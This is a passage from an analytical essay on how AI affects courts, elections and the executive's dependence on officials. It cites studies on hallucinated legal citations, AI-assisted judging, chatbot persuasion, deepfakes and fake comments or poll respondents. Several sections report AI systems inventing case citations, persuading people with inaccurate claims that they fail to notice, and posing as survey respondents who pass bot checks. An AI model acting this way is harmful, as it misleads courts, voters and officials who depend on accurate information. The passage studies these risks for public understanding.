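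It is less clear what the new plaintiffs gain from suing. According to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Shah and Levy find that outright wins are still rare, at under 1% of the cases that end within 180 days. In this group, settlements rose from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter, while dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or two to three extra dismissals for every extra settlement. Whether the extra settlements outweigh the extra dismissals depends on what the settlements were worth, which the figures do not show.

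In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looks for signs of AI drafting by scoring free-form complaints on three features of the prose: even sentence lengths, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts that baseline, which leaves 13.9% of the later free-form complaints as probable AI drafts.

The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. They had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 for unflagged complaints from the same period. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the unflagged ones. The flagged complaints showed no sign of a better win rate, although very few cases reached a judgment for either side. First-time filers were also more common in the flagged group (79.4% against 70.2%), so the group is not just a few habitual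 litigants.

Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may expand access to drafting without expanding access to a remedy. A chatbot can add citations to a weak claim but cannot supply the missing facts. If the dismissed claims are weak in this way, judges are right to dismiss them. It would be more worrying if judges were reading polished filings from people without lawyers less generously because they had started to distrust them. The dismissal rates fit both explanations. They also cover only cases that have ended, so they leave out claims that survive longer.

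### Invented citations in briefs and rulings

Language models can produce convincing citations to cases that never existed, an error known as a hallucination. The best-known count of such incidents is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. With a few exceptions, it excludes mere allegations.

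At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's own page listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026. The latest count, from the legal software vendor Vaquill, is 2,184 on 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. The total has tripled in less than ten months, but it is no longer accelerating. Charlotin added about five cases a day both from December to May and from May to October. These rates depend partly on how quickly he finds and records decisions, so they are only a rough guide to how often the problem occurs.

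The entries include fictional cases, false quotations from real cases, and real cases that a party misdescribed. The earliest entries involve both lawyers and self-represented people. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge asked for copies, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented, and he fined them and their firm $5,000. A month earlier, an appeal court in Western Australia had found that a man representing himself relied on fictitious authorities, possibly with help from a chatbot.

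Every confirmed entry in the database is a case where somebody caught the mistake. The entries show that the problem is widespread and takes up judges' time, but not how many false citations went unnoticed. Judges too can no longer treat polished writing as a sign of knowledge. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, said she has seen better pleadings from people without lawyers, Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports. She has also read a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that its cases did not exist.

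Better software will help, but it has not solved the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they looked up real documents before answering. Those systems are now old, but Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test of more complex legal work in which the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks.

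Errors are more serious in a ruling, because a ruling binds the parties and other courts may follow it. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out mistakes. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit in an opinion that contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in an order that named people who were not parties and misquoted the law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

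Two withdrawn orders are very few for a system that receives about 300,000 civil lawsuits a year. In both cases, the parties had capable lawyers who read the rulings closely and got the mistakes corrected. Someone without a lawyer might not recognise a false quotation, and would have more trouble persuading the court to fix it. It is reasonable to suspect, though unproven, that other errors have survived in such cases.

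### Rules that a machine can apply

AI could change the nature of judging even if it never invented a case. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman (2019) contrast the ideal of equitable justice, which relies on discretion and moral judgement about the particular case, with that of codified justice, which relies on standard procedures that treat similar cases alike. They argue that AI adjudication favours codified justice because it is efficient and looks impartial. As people get used to it, they may also come to value consistency more and discretion less, which makes further automation easier to accept.

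Suppose the law lets a tenant appeal late if she has "good cause". A judge can hear that she was caring for her dying mother and decide whether that is enough. An automated system works more easily with a fixed test, such as a hospital certificate from the fortnight in question. The test is quicker, harder to manipulate and does not depend on the judge's mood. But if her mother died at home, her only useful argument is that the test should not apply to her, and someone needs the authority to accept it.

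Re and Solow-Niederman wrote before modern language models, which can read the tenant's letter and discuss whether her reasons are good, so their claim needs an update. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) provides a useful test. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a simulated war-crimes appeal that an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a judge, but none worked.

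This supports the idea that a machine judge would favour rules even when it can read prose, but the evidence comes from one model and one unusual case, and newer models might behave differently. It is also unclear whether the model or the human judges did better. A commentary on the experiment, reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that it shows either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. If the defendant's personality was legally irrelevant, the judges were wrong to be influenced by it. But a legal system in which nobody can respond to a sympathetic case has lost the ability to make exceptions that strict rules sometimes need.

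The case for consistency is strongest in sentencing, where similar offenders can get very different punishments depending on the judge. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences from language models with sentences from human judges. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. All the models deviated less from it than individual judges did, and the researchers conclude that well-prompted models may be more accurate.

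That conclusion goes too far, because the judges' average may not be the right sentence. Suppose three judges choose two, four and six years, which average to four, and a model chooses five. The model is one year from that average, while the judges are 1.3 years from it on average. But if the right sentence was two years, the model is wrong by three years and the judges by only two on average. The study is good evidence that models are consistent, which matters to defendants whose sentences would otherwise depend on which judge they got. It does not show that the models are right, and a consistent error would affect every defendant.

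Some judges already consult models about the meaning of words. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, has used AI for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of statutory language (Schneier and Sanders, *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). Supporters hope this will make interpretation more objective, which Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, consider a false promise. The judge still chooses the model, the question and whether to follow the answer, so she keeps her discretion, but the parties have a harder time arguing with it. Schneier and Sanders add that she may have no duty to reveal that she consulted a model. They do not object to individual judges choosing their own tools, but they worry that one company's product could come to dominate the judiciary. An appeals court using the same product might then repeat the trial court's error, as with the shared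 case summary in the benefits agency.

### What judges did with an assistant

The most impressive evidence for AI in courts comes from Pakistan, which has 2.26 million pending cases and fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the control group received only the general course.

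Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as judges who had access to it but took only the general course. Court districts with more of these trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% above the average. Appeals fell slightly, the judgments were slightly better written, and Mehmood and colleagues found little sign of new religious or gender bias.

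By the same queue formula, a small gain in capacity can cut delays sharply. If the court with 98 filings a day could raise its capacity by 6.3%, from 100 cases to 106.3, its delay would fall from 0.5 days to about 0.12. For people who wait years for a decision, that kind of improvement could do more for the rule of law than any safeguard against AI.

The trial is less reassuring about the quality of judgement. People appeal when they notice a mistake and can afford to challenge it, so a fall in appeals is only weak evidence of better decisions. A readable judgment can still apply a standard too mechanically. But the judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with writing, and the targeted training encouraged them to use it for improving and summarising text rather than for open-ended legal questions. They seem to have still decided the cases themselves, at least during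 the study, which is evidence against the view that any use of AI by a court displaces its judges.

### Who would learn to judge

Lawyers also learn to judge by drafting. A clerk who has to write out the reasons for a decision sometimes discovers that they don't support it, and a judge who corrects the clerk's draft can explain why. A clerk who only fixes a model's draft may miss both lessons. The Neals and Wingate incidents both began with junior people using AI for work that would normally have trained them.

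The effect could take a long time to appear. Pakistan recruits junior judges by examination and fills most of its higher trial-court posts by promotion, which means many of today's beginners will be senior judges in fifteen or twenty years. The current senior judges learned without AI and can probably tell when a machine's draft is wrong. A court could therefore look safe while failing to train their successors.

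In Posner and Saran's experiment, law students decided much as GPT-4o did, following precedent and ignoring sympathy, while judges decided differently. If years of practice explain the difference, judges with less of that practice might stay closer to the students. This is only a small hint of what might be lost. The difference could also come from age or the kind of person who becomes a judge, and someone who prefers strict rule-following would not call the change a loss.

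Loss of judicial skill is therefore an inference. Researchers could test it fairly easily by taking JudgeGPT away from a random group of judges after a year and comparing their judgments with those of colleagues who never had it. Courts could also reduce the risk by having trainees write their own reasons before they see the machine's version. This would give up some of the time saved, so the rule would be hard to keep when the backlog is growing.

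### Building judicial review into AI

*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2026, first published in 2022) proposes building the principles of judicial review into the design of automated decisions. It starts from John Hart Ely's theory that unelected judges should mostly defer to elected politicians, but may overrule a legislature when the political process shuts people out or systematically ignores a minority. Katyal sees a similar failure in AI. A system may treat members of a group unfairly if the group is missing from the training data or if the data record past discrimination against it, and those members have no vote on the system's design.

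Her main proposal is to separate the system that makes a decision from the body that reviews it, much as constitutions separate legislatures from courts. An independent reviewer would examine whether a system disadvantages particular groups, and could recommend that an organisation change it or not adopt it. Where suing is too difficult, she suggests new bodies that work somewhat like courts. People affected by a decision would also have a right to learn the reasons and challenge them.

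Katyal cites a case from Houston, where the school district used a private company's secret algorithm to evaluate teachers and dismissed some of them. Experts who saw the source code concluded that the teachers could not meaningfully verify their own scores. In 2017 a federal court accepted the teachers' objection that being unable to verify their scores denied them due process, and the case settled a few months later. The teachers needed an institution that could demand an explanation from the district, and the court filled that role.

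The proposal is attractive because it protects contestability directly and accepts that AI can be useful. Its weakness is that the reviewer may not be independent. Katyal offers the EU's data protection impact assessments as a model, in which an organisation examines a risky use of personal data before starting it. But the organisation is then largely reviewing its own plan. A real equivalent of judicial review would need reviewers whom the operator cannot appoint, pay or dismiss. They would also need enough time to look at individual cases, or they would build up the same backlog as the courts.

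## Elections and the signals citizens send to government

Elections, like courts, are a check on government. They work when voters form judgements about the candidates, officials count the votes correctly, losers accept the result, and winners later face voters again with a real chance of losing. AI could slowly weaken any of these conditions. Voters could come to rely on advice that is persuasive but wrong. False stories could provoke threats that drive experienced election staff out of their jobs. Defeated candidates could more easily dismiss real evidence as fake, and a government with better tools of persuasion than its opponents could become very hard to remove.

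There is little sign so far that AI has changed the outcome of a national election. The bigger worry is the letters, public comments, opinion polls and petitions that legislators and agencies use to learn what people want between elections. These are easier to fake than votes, and nobody supervises how they are counted.

### How well chatbots persuade

Two large studies of AI persuasion appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The *Science* paper, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues first released as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), covers three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model set up to change their minds, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

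The most persuasive of the 19 models, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points on average. Conversations lasted about nine minutes. Models were most persuasive when told to offer facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those given only this basic instruction.

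Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, so the old fear of campaigns exploiting secret psychological profiles looks exaggerated. Extra training mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small, freely available model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and a second model pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to remain limited to a few rich companies or governments. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

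In the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. They also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and found that roughly a third of the effect persisted for more than a month. Accuracy was a problem in this study too, and a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) warns that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when their instructions tell them to be truthful.

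*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living, which neither earlier paper did. It covered 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the debaters by 8.3. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It also raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as the canvassers did, although participants had only a £1 bonus to give.

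The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Participants were bad at spotting false claims. How much they felt their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This is the most troubling result for voters' judgement. Voters aren't harmed when good evidence changes their minds, but if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, a campaign has little reason to check its facts.

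### From an experiment to an election

An effect of 13 points in an experiment means that the average rating moved 13 points on a scale, not that 13% of voters will switch sides. Someone who goes from 15 to 28 out of 100 still opposes the policy and may never vote on it. But among participants who initially opposed the position their partner argued for, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

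The effect on a whole electorate also depends on how many people a campaign reaches and how much of the change lasts:

average shift = share of voters reached × shift that remains on polling day

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about politics, and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a campaign persuaded 5% of voters to have such a conversation just before polling day, the average shift across all voters would be about 0.65 points (0.05 × 12.9). If they had it ten months earlier, the shift would be about 0.1 points by polling day (0.05 × 1.9). Opponents with the same technology could cancel out much of either shift.

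Even 5% may be too high. The researchers paid participants, and those in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign has to find people who will spend 15 minutes arguing with its chatbot, and the most willing may already agree with the campaign.

In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that observers have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections. They cite research on ordinary campaigns, including Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, more than 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Voters already have party loyalties, group identities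 and views about their own finances, and they pay little attention to most messages.

Those studies tested advertisements and human campaigners, so they leave open whether a long conversation with an AI chatbot would also fail to persuade people. They do show that heavy spending is not enough to win people over, and AI does not lengthen people's attention spans.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If half of all voters used assistants with a similar lean, and this shifted those users' views by a lasting 1.9 points, the average across all voters would move by almost one point. No rival campaign would automatically cancel out this shift, because voters on both sides would be using the same few products. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could gain power, since they can decide which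 positions a model will generate arguments for.

A slight lean in the answers of ordinary AI assistants is the most plausible way for persuasion to erode elections slowly, and the least tested. The models in the experiments were instructed to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant mostly answers questions, and a slight lean in those answers may have no lasting effect. To find out, researchers would need to give people different assistants for months and compare how their views change.

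### Two elections full of AI propaganda

Earlier elections gave little support to the most alarming predictions. Research by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, cited by Government Technology, found AI interference in 19 of more than 100 national elections held since 2023, and no clear sign that it had significantly changed results compared with the polls. Campaigns used AI much more heavily in two 2026 elections, which offer a more recent test.

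Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party spent 16 years reshaping Hungary's courts and building a media system in its own favour, but lost the election on 12 April to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a handout from the campaign network D-Hub, reports that Tisza won 55.3% of the vote and 141 seats, against 36.7% and 52 seats for Fidesz. Turnout was 79%.

AI images and videos were everywhere in Hungary's election campaign, as the fact-checkers Fülöp and Teczár (2026) describe in *Orbán’s Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*. The most famous one showed a Hungarian soldier being shot at the Ukrainian front while his daughter cried for him at home. An outlet linked to an opposition party made more realistic fakes, which showed interviews with postal voters. Fülöp and Teczár think most of this material was meant to stir up emotion, which it could do even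 when viewers knew it was fake.

Péter Krekó, a social psychologist interviewed in *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (Teczár, 2026), says that most voters had seen AI-generated content and strongly disapproved of it. The media researcher Ágnes Urbán thinks Fidesz started using AI too early and too crudely. People don't need much political sophistication to doubt a picture of Magyar on a leash held by a German politician.

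The result has other explanations. *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (Demeny and Krekó, 2026) reports that the share of Hungarians who saw a threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. Magyar also warned his supporters about smears before they appeared, and talked about prices, public services and corruption. Meta and Google had stopped carrying political advertisements in Europe, which made it harder for Fidesz to use its money. Fülöp and Teczár are right that nobody can prove how much disinformation helped or hurt either side.

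Hungary shows that AI propaganda is not enough to keep an unpopular government in power, even one with a large media advantage. It also shows that a propaganda campaign has little need for AI. Krekó says that in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, more than half of voters went to the polls believing that an opposition victory would send Hungarian men to the front. This fits Simon and Altay's view that politicians who are willing to lie matter more than the tools they use.

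The American midterms of 3 November were a bigger test of AI advertising. In early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, backed by just under $80 million in spending. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that by the last weekend before the vote there were almost 300, and spending had passed $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

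The Democrats won by a landslide. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won his Senate race even though one AI advertisement showed him plotting inside a Trojan horse to take over the state and another showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". These results are weak evidence of how the advertisements affected voters, because polls had predicted a Democratic victory. The advertisements could have won the Republicans some votes, lost them some or made no difference. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar places where people saw different numbers of these advertisements.

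Many of the advertisements were also deliberately absurd. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told KPBS that by 2028 voters will not be able to tell AI advertisements from ordinary ones. Neither election tested the long, fact-filled conversations that worked so well in the experiments, at least not on a scale that anyone has measured. The elections are good evidence that flooding a campaign with synthetic images does not win it, but they provide much less evidence about chatbots.

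### Counting the votes and accepting defeat

CNA cites reports by the *New York Times* and *Politico* that there was no sign of hacked voting systems or altered ballot counts in the midterms. AI is more likely to harm the count indirectly, through the people who run it. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI-supported conspiracy theories are part of the cause. If experienced officials resign, their replacements will probably make more innocent mistakes, which can feed further conspiracy theories. That would be the kind of slow erosion the accumulation argument describes, although how much of it is due to AI is unknown.

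The work of protecting elections is also moving from government to private companies. The US government cut back its election protection teams in 2025, and CNA reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up their own units to watch for harmful content. A company can do this work well, but it can also close its unit at any time, and voters cannot stop it.

To accept an election result, the losers and their supporters need some evidence that both sides believe. Fakes threaten this by giving people an excuse to reject real evidence. A dishonest politician's benefit from this excuse is called the liar's dividend. A politician caught on tape can claim the tape is fake, which may make people unsure what happened or rally supporters against whoever released it.

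In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Politicians who did this gained support across party groups and did better than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. It did not reduce people's general trust in the media, and fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

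Video may not offer that protection for much longer. Schiff and colleagues released their results in 2023, when convincing AI video was still rare. People who have since seen many realistic fakes may be readier to doubt a real recording, and chatbots can't yet reliably tell them whether it is real. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests between February and August 2026 in which popular chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, sometimes even when they had generated the material themselves.

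People already dismiss real evidence in this way. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim that photographs of crowds at a Kamala Harris rally were fake because her plane did not reflect the crowd. The plane was angled away from the crowd, and thousands of attendees, along with journalists who had taken their own pictures, could confirm that the crowd was real. A dispute over what happened in a counting room at two in the morning might have only a handful of witnesses, and half the country might already distrust them.

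### Trust, and the case against alarm

Many people worry about deepfakes even where their effects are hard to find. In a survey cited by KPBS, 61% of Americans, including 58% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans, were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that gradual loss of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes, and that election results cannot show this loss.

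Ahmed is right that a normal-looking election result would not reveal a loss of trust, but a survey after a single election wouldn't either. People can worry about deepfakes and still accept the count. A better measure would ask supporters of the losing side, after each election, whether they believe officials counted the votes correctly. If the share who said yes fell steadily, and fell faster where people had seen more AI content, that would support Ahmed's view. The finding that false claims of misinformation did not change general trust in the media is slight evidence against it.

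Simon and Altay worry that the focus on AI distracts from older and more serious threats, such as keeping people from voting, intimidating election officials and attacking journalists. Exaggerated warnings may also do harm, because if officials keep telling people that they can't believe anything they see, some will stop believing things that are true. But advance warnings seem to have helped in Hungary, where experts and Magyar's campaign predicted specific smears and Russian tactics. Unlike a general warning, which mostly makes people suspicious, a specific one gives them something to check.

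In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon suggests that the way governments, politicians and the news media use AI could do more harm than AI built to win elections. People in many countries already dislike such uses and generally expect them to make these institutions worse. If they come to believe that software writes the news and decides their claims, they may trust the institutions less even if the work is as good as before.

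Simon's evidence is about what people expect, so it does not show that trust has fallen because of AI. Some distrust would also be deserved, since a person who loses an appeal because two officials relied on the same faulty summary should trust the appeals office less. But Simon's suggestion makes the accumulation argument easier to believe, because it does not require a manipulator. Each agency could adopt a useful tool and lose a little public confidence, and people would then be more likely to believe a losing candidate who claimed that the election authority's software was rigged. Simon thinks that elected leaders who ignore the law are a much bigger problem than AI's persuasive powers, and the record of democratic backsliding supports this view.

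### Letters, comments and polls

Officials check that each voter is on the register and give her one ballot, but letters to representatives usually get little checking. Legislators have relied instead on the effort of writing as a sign that people care. AI weakens that sign by making letters easier to write.

Suppose one in ten constituents cares strongly about a bill, and those who do are ten times as likely as the others to write to their legislator. About 53% of the letters then come from people who care strongly. If an AI assistant makes writing so easy that people who care strongly are only twice as likely to write as the others, their share of the letters falls to 18%. All the letters are genuine in both cases, but the legislator learns much less from each one in the second. If she responds by ignoring her mail, the people who care most lose their influence too.

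Fake letters make it harder for legislators to know what citizens want, and they have been hard to recognise for years. In a 2020 field experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 emails to roughly 7,200 American state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. On three of the six issues, legislators answered both kinds at about the same rate. On the other three, GPT-3's emails got fewer replies, but only by about two percentage points. A reply does not show that an email changed a vote, and busy staff may answer letters they suspect are fake. Still, newer models write much better than GPT-3, so the gap has probably not grown.

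Fake public comments on proposed regulations were a problem even before language models were common. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. Many repeated the same few templates, which made them easier to spot, but a language model can write a different comment for each invented citizen.

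In principle, fake public comments should matter less than fake votes, because an agency is supposed to weigh the arguments in the comments rather than count them. But staff have to read the submissions to find new arguments, so fakes can still create a backlog. They can also hide a comment from a small business or a patient that describes a problem nobody in the agency had thought of.

Opinion polls used to be a way to avoid these problems, because pollsters chose whom to ask. Many polls now use online volunteers, and AI can pose as one. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks that surveys use to catch bots and inattentive people. A few dozen such respondents could change who leads a close poll. If a poll of 1,500 people splits 51% to 49%, the leader is 30 answers ahead, and adding 31 fake answers for the other candidate would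 reverse the lead.

A false lead in a close race does limited harm, because random sampling error in a poll of that size is already about 2.5 points either way, and the election soon exposes a bad forecast. Polls about policy are more vulnerable. If a survey finds that most residents support closing a hospital, there may be no later vote to reveal that a tenth of the respondents did not exist. Pollsters can protect themselves by drawing names at random from an official register and contacting those people by post or in person, but this costs more and takes more time and effort than online polling.

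### Ballot initiatives

Petitions are more powerful than letters where enough signatures can force a public vote on a law. The political scientist David Altman regards these citizens' initiatives as safety valves, because they give people a lawful way to act when politicians ignore them. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI will make initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting the text, organising the collection of signatures and tailoring messages to voters. This could help citizens, but it could also leave less time for deliberation and make politics unstable.

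He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system with hidden backers finds public anger about immigration and drafts an initiative for mass deportation. The initiative qualifies within days instead of years. Fake personas, posing as mothers, soldiers and factory workers, then argue for it in thousands of online forums, and 58% of voters approve it. Nobody breaks the rules on initiatives, yet the result causes a constitutional crisis.

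The scenario is useful because it shows which steps AI makes easy and which it doesn't. A machine can write a bill in minutes, but real people still have to sign the petition and a majority of voters has to approve it. That makes support for an initiative much harder to fake than support in a public comment period. Altman's evidence from past elections is also thin. He mentions a fabricated recording of a liberal candidate that circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election, but nobody knows whether it changed the result. He also sees similar dynamics in the 2016 Brexit vote, which took place years before generative AI could have played much of a part.

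Still, voters may be easier to persuade about an initiative than about a candidate. A party label helps them judge a candidate quickly, but they may have no settled view on a technical law. The Massachusetts experiment suggests that a chatbot can change opinions on such a question. If groups can put ten initiatives on a ballot instead of two, voters will also have less time to think about each one.

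Governments could respond to machine-assisted campaigns by requiring more signatures for ballot initiatives. That would keep out some of these campaigns, but it would be hardest on volunteers without money, whom initiatives are meant to help. A fixed period between an initiative qualifying and the vote would treat all campaigns alike and give opponents time to organise. Altman proposes watermarks on AI content, independent audits of algorithms, and AI platforms run in the public interest. Watermarks would do little about a persuasive argument in plain text, since a person can remove them by rewriting it.

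### Using AI to help people deliberate

Altman's preferred alternative is for AI to help citizens think through a question together, and there is some experimental evidence that it can. The language model that Tessler and colleagues tested as a mediator in 2024 is known as the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It takes small groups of people through a political question in several steps:

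1. Each person privately writes down an opinion.
2. The model drafts several statements that the group might agree on.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the best overall support.
4. The participants criticise that statement, and the model revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, who chose the machine's statements over the human mediators' 56% of the time. They also rated its statements as clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process, and the final statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view.

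A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and not all the human mediators were professionals. It matters more that the machine did about as well as people, because the need for mediators limits how many groups can deliberate at once. Good mediators are expensive, so most citizens' assemblies are small and rare. A city could afford to run hundreds of groups if software did the drafting.

An AI mediator that can write statements people like could also steer them towards the answer its owner prefers. The participants might not notice, much as people in the persuasion experiments failed to notice inaccurate claims. A city could reduce this risk by publishing the individual opinions, with names removed, so that anyone could check whether the final statement reflected them. It could also have some groups use a different model or a human mediator, and investigate any consistent differences in their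 conclusions.

Choosing participants at random from the population register would prevent people from gaining extra influence by sending more text, as they can with letters and comments. Those chosen would still need a reason to spend an evening taking part. The citizens who discussed fake advertisements in Taiwan in 2024 could see their proposals become law, but the Habermas Machine experiments did not test whether officials would act on what the groups wrote.

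## Officials, agencies and the limits on executive power

Even a government that ignores its citizens' complaints needs clerks to process files, police officers to make arrests, and taxpayers to pay for both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence may restrain governments even more than elections do, and that AI could weaken it.

The best evidence comes from two welfare systems, in Australia and the Netherlands, that used much simpler software than today's AI. Both harmed large numbers of people after software took over work that officials used to do. People inside both governments knew about the legal problems for years, which suggests that keeping humans involved may not be enough.

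### Why governments need people

States need their citizens' money, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this gave rulers a reason to share power. A country that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state has to recruit its security services from the population, so it can't treat people so badly that those services let the state fall.

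Officials also use their own judgement when they apply the law, and some refuse orders, which a government can see as a defect. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, as long as someone controls them, don't take bribes, build independent power bases or object on principle. They therefore appeal both to ministers who want to end corruption and to ministers who want obedience.

Suppose a minister orders something unlawful, and each official who handles the order has a 2% chance of reporting it to a court, a newspaper or parliament. If 100 officials have to take part and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87% (1 − 0.98^100). If software does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance falls to about 10%. The 87% figure is probably too high, because real officials watch one another and a boss who punishes one or two of them can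 silence a whole office. But the order is still easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it.

The argument about taxes is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that AI could reduce citizens' economic, ideological, political and military leverage all at once, whereas in the past people who lost one kind could often use another.

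Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue, at least for several decades. Most rich countries also still depend heavily on taxing wages. Losing officials who can object is the more immediate concern, and governments have already tried doing without them.

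### Robodebt

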